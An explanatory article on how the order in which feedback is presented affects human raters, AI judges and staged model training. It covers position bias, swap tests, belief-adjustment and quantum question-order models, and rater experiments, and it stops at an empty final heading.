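# Order effects and path dependence in sequential human and AI feedback

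## What it means for the order of feedback to matter

The language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude get much of their manner from feedback, meaning judgments by people or other models about which answers are good. This feedback comes in sequence. A rater reads one answer before the other and finishes one item before starting the next, an automated editor applies criticisms one at a time, and a developer trains the model in successive stages. An *order effect* is a difference in a judgment or output caused only by the sequence in which the same material appears.

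Psychologists knew about order effects in human judgment long before language models existed. In AI training, those judgments also become data that shape a model many people use. A bias caused by presentation order may disappear along the way or persist in the finished model.

### From a judgment to a model's behaviour

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with whatever is under the sink. Answer A suggests baking soda, vinegar and hot water, in three sentences. Answer B is three paragraphs long, also covers bleach, and warns that mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine gas.

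A rater can score each answer alone, say from 1 to 5, or compare two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes comparison as the common practice. The rater often uses a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but training usually keeps only which answer was better. The result is a *preference pair*, two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. The rater may also be an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or compares answers. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at about a dollar or more and that of an AI judgment at under a cent, which explains much of the appeal of AI judges.

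A *preference model* (many papers call it a reward model) turns such pairs into scores. It is a language model with a small extra part that outputs one number, r, for any answer. The usual formula links the numbers to the picks:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give answer A an even chance of being picked, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual picks as likely as possible. The developer then uses the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring answers more frequent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure as a loop of collecting judgments, refitting the preference model and training the assistant further.

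Direct preference optimisation (*DPO*) does not use a separate preference model. It trains the assistant directly to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to a frozen earlier copy of the assistant.

Neither route accounts for order. The formula includes the two answers and which one the rater picked, but not which answer the rater read first or which items the rater had already read. Lambert lists this among the gaps between theory and practice, because people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while the method treats every label as independent. Training therefore treats any effect of order on the rater's choice as if it came from the answers themselves.

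Some training text comes from a *critique-revision loop*. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using one written instruction (a *principle*), and rewrites it. It then repeats the process on the rewrite with a new principle. Anthropic's Constitutional AI made the procedure well known.

### Four places where sequence enters

Even a single comparison of answers to the drain question can have an order effect, because someone has to put A or B first. *Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer the answer in a given slot, first or second, whatever its quality. Psychology has two older, related terms, *primacy* for extra weight on what came first and *recency* for extra weight on what came last. People reading two answers side by side can look back, but people listening to them can't, and *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports recency effects in people who hear spoken answers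 one after the other.

Order also matters across the items that one rater sees. *Contrast* is the movement of a judgment away from the previous item, so answer B may look impressive after ten careless answers and ordinary after ten excellent ones. *Assimilation* is the opposite, a movement towards the previous item. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports an example of contrast from an annotator who rated texts for subjectivity. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to score the next texts lower. This is only one person's remark, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a rater can experience the effect. *Anchoring* is a related pull towards a value seen earlier, even an uninformative one. For example, a rater's score for B might drift towards 4 because the screen still shows "4 out of 5" from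 another task.

When a model revises an answer in rounds, the same instructions can produce different final texts depending on their order. Suppose the model revises answer B under two principles, "be safe" and "be brief". If safety comes first, the model may expand the chlorine warning in one round and cut it as padding in the next. If brevity comes first, it trims the answer and then adds a warning, which stays because no other round follows.

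Lastly, the order of training stages can matter. Suppose the pair "B beats A" is in a set of safety examples, and the developer also has a set that favours short answers. Training on safety and then brevity may produce a different assistant than training in the reverse order. In Lambert's account, the early InstructGPT recipe went from imitation of good answers to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 went from a small imitation stage to reinforcement learning, then back to imitation, then to reinforcement learning again. Lambert writes that developers apply these methods "in various orders" and expects good practice for interleaving them to emerge as the field matures.

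Some order effects don't last. If one rater marks B down after a run of excellent answers, and the next hundred raters see B among different answers, the first rater's low score has almost no effect on the average. *Path dependence* means that the end state of a process depends on the order of its steps. Two steps *commute* if either order gives the same result, as with adding milk and sugar to coffee, but not with putting on socks and shoes.

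Collecting preferences can itself be path dependent. Lambert notes that when raters judge every turn of a conversation, the conversation traditionally continues from the chosen answer. If a rater picks answer A over answer B because A came first, the user's next message will be a reply to A. The conversation that would have followed B is never collected, and shuffling the later turns cannot recover it.

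### Effects that average out and effects that stay

Suppose A's true score is half a point above B's, so the formula gives A 62% of the picks. If a position bias adds one point to whichever answer comes first, A wins 82% of the time in the first slot and 38% in the second. When a coin toss decides the order of each comparison, A wins about 60% overall. The better answer still leads, by slightly less than it should, and the bias mostly adds noise. But if A always comes second, B wins 62% of the picks and the preference model learns to rank B above A.

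Averaging works when the order is unrelated to the content. It fails when a team always lists the new model's answer first, and collecting more data in that order makes the result look more certain without reducing the error. Using many AI judgments doesn't fix this either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but low in bias, while AI data are less noisy but more biased. One AI judge asked a thousand times probably leans the same way each time, whereas a thousand people may lean in different directions.

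*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that inconsistencies in human ratings need not cancel out at scale. In one dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random error around a common mean would not produce this difference. The evidence comes from similar prompts and not from reversed orders, so it shows that inconsistencies can fail to cancel out, but not that order is the cause.

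Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, observe that a random running order makes competitions fairer in aggregate, but each competition still has to commit to one order. Similarly, a company that releases an AI model has usually run its training stages in only one sequence. Users get the model that sequence produced, including any effects of the order, rather than an average of the models that other sequences would have produced.

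### When a later judgment ought to differ

It is tempting to call all of this bias. Some of it is sound reasoning by a rater who cannot see ahead.

Wang and Pananjady consider a rater who scores items one at a time, cannot revise earlier scores, and has to estimate where each item stands within the whole set without knowing the range in advance. They prove that if every order of the items is equally likely, the score that minimizes squared error for the item in place t is r/(t + 1), where r is its rank among the items so far, counted from the worst. A random sample of t items should be spread evenly across the full range, so the item ranked r of t probably sits about r/(t + 1) of the way up. The first item therefore gets 1/2 whatever its quality, and the second gets 1/3 or 2/3, depending on whether it is worse or better than the first. The scores become more accurate as the rater sees more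 items.

Suppose five answers to the drain question arrive in this order: the worst, the third best, the second best, the best, and the second worst. The worst answer scores 1/2 because the rater has nothing to compare it with. The second worst arrives last, ranks second from the bottom among the five, and scores 2/6. The worst answer therefore scores higher than the second worst, although the rater made the best available guess both times. A developer who turns those two scores into a preference pair will train on a pair that ranks the worse answer higher.

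The defence applies when scores are on a relative scale and the rater is still learning the range. It does not justify position bias in pairwise comparisons, where the judge can see both answers and their positions carry no information about quality. It also does little to justify order effects on absolute questions, such as whether an answer tells the user to mix bleach and vinegar.

### How to detect an order effect

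Judges also change their own choices for reasons unrelated to order, so we first need to know how often they do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If the researchers had reversed the order in the second session, counting every changed choice as an order effect would have wrongly attributed the other 32% to order.

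AI judges can be far steadier. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed identical requests to a model and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in roughly 9% of pairs, more often than repetition alone did, which is evidence of an order effect. Steadiness alone does not make a judge fair, since a judge that always picks the first slot is perfectly consistent across identical requests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the judge with the best repeat score it tested was also among the most position-biased.

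The standard check for a pair is the *swap test*, which gives the same judge the same two answers in both orders to see whether the same answer wins. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) queries the judge twice per pair and counts any verdict that does not switch slots when the answers do. If A wins from both slots, the preference for A is at least stable. If the first slot wins both times, the winning answer depended on the order. A judge may also call a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates such cases from full reversals. A swap test does not show which of two conflicting verdicts was right, and a judge can pass it while being wrong in both orders.

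An immediate swap test works badly on people because they remember what they have just read, so experimenters give different people different orders. They can *randomise*, drawing each person's order by chance, or *counterbalance*, making each order occur equally often (half the raters see A first, half see B first). Jhangiani, Chiang, Cuttler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Research Methods in Psychology* that counterbalancing keeps order from being mistaken for a difference between the items, and lets the researcher analyse each order separately to see whether order had an effect. In the Estonian project, every annotator had a private random order, which protects the averages from order effects. But no two annotators shared a sequence, so nobody could tell how much of their disagreement came from the sequence and how much from the people.

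The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of items (six items have 720), so researchers often use a Latin square, a small set of orders in which each item takes each place once. The textbook's example for four items is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC, and it wrongly says that each item also precedes and follows every other item once. B comes directly after A in three of the four rows, and A never comes directly after B, so this set would not balance out a contrast effect of A on B. In the set ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB, each letter takes each place once and directly follows every other letter exactly once.

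### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show that order could matter, and in which direction, given assumptions about how a rater or a training algorithm works, but it can't show how large the effect is in practice. Randomised experiments with people can measure the effect, at least for the task studied. Because chance decides who sees which order, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the order. But volunteers on a short task may not behave like paid raters in their sixth week. Swap tests on AI judges cost less and are cleaner, since the model can judge each order with no memory of the other. They show that a verdict changed for that judge and that wording, but not whether a model trained on those verdicts would turn out differently.

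Researchers can test for path dependence directly only by running a process to completion in more than one order, either rearranging the principles in a revision loop or swapping the stages of a training run. Training runs are expensive, so experiments seldom include many of them. Two runs in the same order also differ somewhat by chance, so a single run in each order is weak evidence unless the difference in results is large.

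Records of real work have real stakes and large samples, which experiments lack, but usually somebody chose the order for a reason. If a competition puts its favourites last, late performers will score well even without a recency effect. The problem is harder with records of multi-round AI training. They document what a developer did and the model that resulted, but there is no model from the same developer trained in the other order to compare it with.

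## Theories of how order changes a judgment

Probability theory provides a baseline for the other theories because it describes a judge for whom order makes no difference. Suppose a rater starts with even odds that an answer about blocked drains is safe to follow. The answer warns against mixing bleach and vinegar, and the rater believes such warnings are four times as common in safe answers as in unsafe ones. The answer also fails to mention gloves, an omission the rater believes is half as common in safe answers as in unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, multiplies the starting odds by each ratio. The result is 1 × 4 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of safe, whether the rater considers the warning or the omission first.

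The two pieces of evidence can be dependent. If careful writers tend to mention both bleach and gloves, the second ratio has to allow for the first, but the final odds are still the same in either order. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, trace this to the fact that "A and B" is the same event as "B and A".

The result holds only if the evidence stays the same when its order changes and the order is not itself a clue, as it is when a lawyer hides the weakest witness in the middle. The judge must also remember everything and give the verdict after the last item. Wang and Pananjady's rater must score each item before seeing the rest, so the rater can reason well and still not meet the condition of judging after the last item.

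The judge also needs one fixed set of starting probabilities. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) considers someone who has several candidate sets and applies Bayes' rule to only some of them. The first piece of evidence affects which sets the person keeps, and later updates start from those sets, so early evidence has extra influence.

Underweighting old beliefs has the opposite effect, as *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* explains. When a belief is expressed as the logarithm of the odds, evidence adds instead of multiplying. Someone who starts at 0 and halves their current number before adding each new item ends at 0 if the evidence is +2 and then −1, but at 1.5 if −1 comes first. Order doesn't matter when someone exaggerates all evidence by the same factor. For example, doubling both items gives a total of 2 in either order.

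Bayes' rule also assumes that the judge is certain of the evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases where that isn't so, now known as Jeffrey conditioning. Say a rater skims a long answer and comes away 80% sure that it contains a warning. Jeffrey's rule takes the 80% as given and revises other beliefs to match:

P(safe) = 0.8 × P(safe if there is a warning) + 0.2 × P(safe if there is none)

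If one skim leaves the rater 80% sure and a second leaves them 30% sure, the rule ends at 30%. Reversing the skims makes it end at 80%, so the two updates do not commute. This is not a defect if the second number is the rater's considered view after both skims, because that view should replace the earlier one. But if each skim is separate evidence, the rater can record how far each should shift the odds, and multiplying those shifts gives the same result in any order.

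### Adjusting one step at a time

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published their belief-adjustment model in 1992. It describes a person who holds a current judgment and moves it for each new item:

new judgment = old judgment + weight × (evidence − reference point)

When the task is to estimate a quantity, such as the overall quality of a set of answers, the reference point is the current judgment. If the judgment starts at 50 and the weight is 0.5, evidence of 90 moves it to 70, and evidence of 30 then brings it back to 50. In the reverse order, the judgment falls to 40 and then rises to 65. The constant weight produces this recency effect, because the last item makes up half of the final judgment, while the first item and the starting point make up a quarter each.

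With weights of 1/2 and then 1/3, both orders end at 56.7, the average of 50, 90 and 30. A running average gives each new item less weight because the item is a smaller share of the total. If the second weight drops further, to 1/4, the judgment ends at 60 when 90 comes first and at 52.5 when 30 comes first, so the first item now has more influence. The same formula can therefore produce primacy, recency or neither, and it makes a definite prediction only when combined with a theory of how the weights change.

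Hogarth and Einhorn say that when evidence counts for or against a claim, the reference point is zero and the weight of each item depends on the current belief. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raises it less. Suppose a positive item closes half the distance to certainty and a negative item removes half of the current belief. Starting from 50%, the positive item followed by the negative one moves the belief to 75% and then to 37.5%. The reverse order moves it to 25% and then to 62.5%.

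If one positive item closes half the remaining distance to 100% and another closes a fifth, a belief that starts at 50% ends at 80% in either order. The model therefore predicts recency for conflicting evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency with conflicting evidence, and a larger effect when the items were further apart in value. Training meant to help people understand the task did not remove the effect.

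The model also predicts that in short, simple tasks the order effect depends on when people respond. It predicts recency if they update their answer after every item, and primacy if they answer once at the end, because they then start from the first item and make a single adjustment for the rest. In complex tasks it predicts recency either way, since people who cannot hold everything in mind update as they go. Hogarth and Einhorn expected attention to decline over long series, which would reduce the weight given to later items and favour primacy.

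Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested part of this with a summary of a criminal case and four pieces each of prosecution and defence evidence. Participants who judged after each piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defence evidence did. Those who judged only after each set of four showed no reliable difference, although the task was complex enough for the model to predict one. In a second study, people judged the first set one piece at a time and the second all at once, and the final figures were 61% and 55%. With 93 participants, that gap could easily be chance, but the study could also have missed a modest recency effect. Asking raters for a running score may therefore create some of the recency found in their ratings.

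Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and if not. In the piece-by-piece group, people's new beliefs roughly matched what Bayes' rule gives from their previous belief and their answers to these questions. Yet their final beliefs differed by 19 points depending on the order of the evidence. Small departures from Bayes' rule at each step could add up to that gap, but more likely the order changed how strong the same evidence seemed. If so, the belief-adjustment model is wrong to treat the value of each item as fixed and to attribute the order effect to how people combine the values.

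### Anchors and contrasts

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) tested anchoring with a starting value that contained no evidence about the answer. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65. The starting values differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, more than a third as much.

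The traditional explanation of anchoring, as *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* summarises it, is that people start from the anchor and adjust until the estimate seems good enough, which usually means they stop too soon. In belief-adjustment terms, the weight is too small. On this view, people who can't or won't make an effort should adjust less, and *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which people with depleted mental resources did. But its own test found that grogginess after waking at night did not make anchoring worse. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, found no evidence that estimates move in one direction away from the anchor. The anchoring effect is much better established than this explanation of it. A rival explanation is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so a high number makes high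 estimates easier to justify.

Anchoring produces assimilation. Contrast needs a different account, and Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, is the classic one. Parducci proposed that people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items in its context (the range) and partly by the share of the other items that it beats (the frequency). With equal weights:

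judgment = ½ × range position + ½ × rank position

Suppose an answer has a quality of 60. Among answers of 20, 30, 40 and 100, it is halfway between the lowest and highest and beats three of the other four, so its judgment is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.75, or 0.625. Among answers of 20, 80, 90 and 100, it is still halfway between the lowest and highest but beats only one. Its judgment falls to 0.375 because the second group has more good answers, even though its own quality is the same.

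Order matters because raters compare each item with the ones they have already seen, so the same item looks better after weak items and worse after strong ones. If raters remember recent items best, the last few they saw affect the comparison most. A rater who sees the whole set before scoring anything should show no order effect.

### When one question changes the next

Pollsters have found both assimilation and contrast in yes-or-no questions. In September 1997 Gallup asked half of its sample whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then whether Al Gore was, and asked the other half in the reverse order. When each man came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3, which is assimilation. A 1995 poll on Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole showed contrast, with Dole's lead growing when each man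 came second.

Wang and Busemeyer looked for a regularity behind these opposite effects. They proposed that the share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both orders. Write AyBn for "yes to A, then no to B", with the first question first:

p(AyBn) + p(AnBy) = p(ByAn) + p(BnAy)

This is the question-order equality, or QQ equality. The figures for the Clinton–Gore poll, leaving out people who gave neither a yes nor a no, are close to it:

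| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| Mixed answers in total | 22.14% | 22.46% |

Order moved about seven points between "no to both" and "yes to both" and hardly touched the total of mixed answers.

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that anything quantum happens in the brain. In their model, an opinion is an arrow of length one, and each possible answer is a direction or a set of directions. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, onto that direction or set. Once the answer is given, the arrow points along that projection, so answering the first question changes the opinion used to answer the second.

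In a simplified illustration of the model, 70% of people say yes for Clinton and 96% for Gore when each comes first. The directions representing the two yes answers are 45 degrees apart, which gives both men 50% when they come second. This version doesn't fit the real poll, because with a single direction per answer, the chance of a yes for Gore after a yes for Clinton must equal the chance of a yes for Clinton after a yes for Gore. In the poll, these were 92% and 74%. The full model avoids this problem by allowing more than one direction per answer.

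The equality holds in the full model too. Let A and B be the projections for a yes to each question. The probabilities of the two mixed answers (yes to one question and no to the other) sum to the expected value of A + B − AB − BA in the person's state. Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged, so the sum is the same in either question order. The model has no parameter that could be adjusted to fit data that violate the equality.

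Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and two experiments of their own. According to Inside Science, 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup. If the equality holds, an order effect on one kind of mixed answer comes with an equal and opposite effect on the other kind. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, report a correlation of −0.82 between the two effects. They add that traditional anchoring models cannot account for the same survey results.

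The clearest exception was a pair of questions about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, which drew 34% mixed answers in one order and 19% in the other. Gallup had read out background on each player before asking about him. The derivation assumes that only the previous answer changes the context, so Wang and Busemeyer say the model predicts this failure. That is fair, but it limits the equality to questions asked with nothing in between. Their laboratory tests were also weak. In one, with just over 100 people in each order, the two totals differed by 7.6 points and still passed as statistically equal.

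Researchers dispute what the equality shows about the mind. Suppose people have fixed opinions on both questions, but a third of them answer the second question by repeating their first answer. The repeaters never give mixed answers, so the total of mixed answers falls by a third in either order, and the equality holds exactly. Since more people trusted only Gore than only Clinton, asking about Gore first also leads more repeaters to say yes to both. This reproduces the Clinton–Gore pattern without quantum mathematics. But repetition cannot explain a 1996 poll on racial hostility, in which the two kinds of mixed answer moved by 12 and 10 points in opposite directions while their total stayed near 19%.

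Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, offer a fuller alternative, in which people follow ordinary probability with random noise and the first question primes the second. They argue that it explains the equality and two other regularities that the quantum model predicts incorrectly. One is the addition law, which says that the sum of people's estimates for A and for B, minus the sum of their estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B", averages close to zero. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) derives order effects from a Bayesian model in which respondents believe the two questions are correlated, but that model need not satisfy the equality.

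Another objection is that people asked A, then B, then A again might be expected to give the same answer to A both times. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the standard quantum formalism cannot combine such stable answers with order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, replied with an experiment on 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and reported that answers to A became less certain after B. The later review *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* still describes repeating the first answer as typical, so the dispute continues. The equality describes many surveys well, but so far it doesn't single out one mechanism.

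The dispute affects what a rater's label means, because if answering the first question helps create the rater's opinion on the second, there may be no preference independent of order to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often construct preferences on the spot, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They distinguish this from variation that depends on presentation order, which they say a model should not learn.

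### Order effects without a biased judge

Order can also decide an outcome even when each individual judgment is stable. Suppose three raters rank three answers. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a knockout decides the winner. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. The other two orders follow the same pattern, and the answer that sits out the first round always wins. Whoever sets the order of comparisons, called the agenda, can therefore pick the winner. All three comparisons would pass a swap test, because the raters' preference within each pair stays the same. Running every pair would expose the cycle, since each answer wins once and loses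 once. A preference model that gives each answer a single score can't represent the cycle, because no three scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. If one answer beats all the others, it wins under every agenda.

Christian List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (working paper 2002, article 2004) extends this kind of analysis from choosing between options to accepting or rejecting linked statements. In the model, an individual or group considers the statements one at a time. If the statements accepted so far logically settle the next one, the individual or group judges it accordingly, and otherwise follows its initial inclination. List calls this rule "priority to the past". It resembles a court following precedent or a government keeping its promises.

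His main example is a three-member government. A majority supports more spending on education, a different majority supports more on health, and another supports more on defence. All three members oppose higher taxes but agree that the three increases together would require them. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out a rise, approves the increases for education and health, and then has to reject the one for defence despite majority support. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and then has to accept a tax rise that every member opposes. Each member's views are consistent, and they are the same in both cases.

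List proves that two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a statement exactly when the initial inclinations contradict each other about it. An individual can avoid this by having consistent views, but a group may still face it even if every member's views are consistent. List shows that no voting rule can guarantee the same outcome in every order if it counts members equally, allows them any consistent views and has to settle every statement. The procedure prevents contradictions in the outcome, so the finished set of decisions gives no sign that another order would have produced a different set. The same is true for a team that writes rating guidelines one rule at a time and treats the earlier rules as settled.

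*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the model to individuals whose choices change with the wording of a problem. Different wordings lead a person to consider background statements in a different order, and the early ones constrain the choice. This resembles anchoring, except that the early statements act through what they imply, so a random number should have no such effect.

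### Telling the accounts apart

A difference between two orders fits most of these theories, so an experiment has to vary something besides order.

| Account | Where order should matter | Where it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment | Conflicting evidence with a response after each item | Evidence for a claim that all points the same way |
| Anchoring | After a number, even a random one | When no earlier value is in view |
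| Range-frequency | After items that change the range or the ranks | When raters see the whole set before scoring |
| Quantum question order | Back-to-back questions, with equal totals of mixed answers | Questions whose projections commute |
| Agenda with a cycle | The winner of a series of comparisons | The verdict on any single pair |
| List's model | Statements that earlier decisions settle | Statements that people judge in isolation |

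Anchoring and contrast are easy to confuse because a rater often sees the previous answer and its score together. A fair test would show some raters an excellent answer without a score, and others a high score without an answer, before the answer they have to judge. Range-frequency theory predicts a lower rating in the first group, and anchoring predicts a higher rating in the second. Raters who see both might show no change because the two effects cancel out.

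## Randomised experiments with human raters

Most AI answers have no agreed true score, so when two orders produce different ratings, it is hard to tell which order gave more accurate ratings. Wang and Pananjady instead asked people to judge the sizes of circles, which can be measured. Online workers saw the circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. They knew how many circles they would see but not how big the circles would be. They earned a bonus for accuracy and couldn't change earlier answers. The circles were easy to tell apart side by side, so most mistakes came from imperfect memory or from not yet knowing the range of sizes.

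In the main experiment, 240 workers each judged five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders, so every circle appeared in every position for 48 workers. The circles' average scores were closest together in the first position and spread out in later ones. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, while the largest scored somewhat higher.

This is roughly what the r/(t + 1) rule described earlier predicts for a rater who is still learning the scale. But the rule gives every first item the same score, whereas these workers gave larger circles higher scores even when those circles came first. Wang and Pananjady suggest that the workers had already got some idea of the scale from the shapes in the instructions and the size of the screen.

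A second experiment found a contrast effect. Twenty-five workers judged five small circles and then five large ones, while another 25 judged the same five large circles twice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the last five circles received an average rating of 8.99 from the first group and 6.78 from the second. The second group had given the same circles an average of 7.94 the first time, and lowered its ratings when no small circles appeared.

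The third experiment used the order from the earlier example of five drain answers, with the smallest circle first, three bigger ones next and the second smallest last. Only 10 of 50 workers scored the last circle above the first. When another 50 workers saw the same set with those two circles swapped, 49 scored them correctly. At the end, the researchers asked which of the two was larger. In the harder order, 25 workers answered correctly, but 16 of those 25 had scored the circles the wrong way round. Wang and Pananjady take this as a sign that people can know the right comparison and leave scores that contradict it. But guessing would also produce about 25 correct answers out of 50, so some of the 16 may have guessed.

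Wang and Pananjady prove that no rater, however careful, can avoid such errors if each score depends only on an item's position in the sequence and its rank among the items so far. Suppose four items arrive in the order worst, second best, best, second worst. The last item ranks second from the bottom and should score above the first. If they instead arrive in the order best, worst, second worst, second best, the last item ranks third from the bottom and should score below the first. The first item gets the same score in both cases because the rater has nothing to compare it with. To get both pairs right, the rater would have to give a fourth item a lower score for ranking third from the bottom than for ranking second from the bottom, which makes no sense because third from the bottom is the better rank.

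### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer who knows the order in which a rater scored the items can try to undo its effect. Wang and Pananjady's algorithm goes through the scores in that order and builds a ranked list. It inserts the t-th item at the rank r, from 1 (worst) to t, that makes r/(t + 1) closest to the item's score.

A rater who follows the rule gives the five drain answers scores of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 2/6. Sorting by these scores puts the fifth answer below the first, even though the first is the worst. The algorithm starts its list with the first answer and puts the second above it, because 2/3 means rank 2 of 2. The third and fourth go on top in turn. The fifth scored 2/6, or rank 2 of 5, so it goes just above the first, and the list matches the true order.

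The method always recovers the true order if the scores follow the rule exactly. If the scores can be off by a small amount and every order of the items is equally likely, the average error grows in proportion to that amount. Wang and Pananjady prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Sorting by raw scores does worse on the first item.

Real raters have some idea of the range before they start. A second version of the algorithm therefore treats the rater as having already seen n₀ items, and replaces t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1. A large n₀ describes an experienced rater and leads to little correction. A developer can estimate n₀ from test items with a known ranking. Wang and Pananjady also suggest choosing the n₀ that makes two raters of the same sequence agree most closely, but leave that procedure for later work.

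In the experiment with all 120 orders, the raw scores already ranked the circles well, and the algorithm over-corrected, most of all when n₀ was small. The algorithm beat the raw scores in the ten-circle experiment with n₀ at 5 or 10, and in the third experiment, but both experiments used sequences designed to mislead the rater. A developer who doesn't know the true ranking can't tell whether a sequence is misleading.

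The model also leaves out anchoring on earlier scores, disagreement about what counts as good, and raters who notice an early mistake but keep to the same standard out of fairness. For these reasons, Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking to flag cases for a second look. They add that people who grade many similar essays full time need less correction, because they know the range and occasional calibration essays keep their scores in line with it. Paid raters who score AI answers for months may be more like those graders than like people judging five circles.

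### Reviewers rating job answers

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, tested order effects on material more like AI answers. About 150 reviewers rated 80 job applicants' written answers to four work-related questions, using a scoring guide to give each answer one to five stars. Each reviewer rated 100 answers, one question at a time, in their own random order.

Answers shown first averaged 3.52 stars, compared with 3.35 overall. The applicants' averages were so close that this gap was as large as the one between the top applicant and the 12th, who was on the borderline for an interview. The advantage reappeared for the first answer to each new question. With about 600 ratings of first answers, a gap of 0.17 is unlikely to be chance if individual ratings vary by around one star.

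The circle experiment doesn't explain this result. Raters who avoid extreme scores at the start should pull the average towards 3, the middle of the scale, but these reviewers moved away from it. They seem to have started out generous. However, the average distance between a reviewer's rating and the average of everyone's ratings fell by about 17% over the first question. This fits the idea that reviewers were learning the scale, although closer agreement doesn't show that their ratings became more accurate.

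The ratings also showed a contrast effect, with an average answer scoring higher right after one of the ten weakest answers and lower right after one of the ten best. The increase after a weak answer was larger than the decrease after a strong one, and it extended to the answers two and three places later.

The Behavioural Insights Team concluded that randomising the order solves the problem, and the hiring platform of its spin-out company, Applied, already did this. Order effects do mostly average out with around 50 ratings per answer, but in AI training data it is common to have only one. Randomising then gives each answer the same chance of benefiting from the order, but doesn't reduce how much the order affects its rating.

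### The order of tweets

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to ordinary data labelling, in which 908 people each checked 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. People used both labels less as they went on. In a linear fit, the 50th tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. The researchers think fatigue or boredom may be the reason.

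The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 44,550 labels. The researchers shuffled the tweets within each batch once, and all 15 people who labelled a batch saw the same order. Each position in the order therefore has only 60 different tweets, and if the later tweets happened to be slightly milder, the same decline would appear without any order effect. The published margins of error match a calculation that treats every label as independent, but labels of the same tweet tend to agree. If they correlate at 0.3, the margins should be more than twice as wide. The decline in hate speech labels could then be due to chance, while the decline in offensive labels would still be distinguishable from chance. Shuffling the tweets separately for each person would have avoided the problem.

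### The order of the two questions

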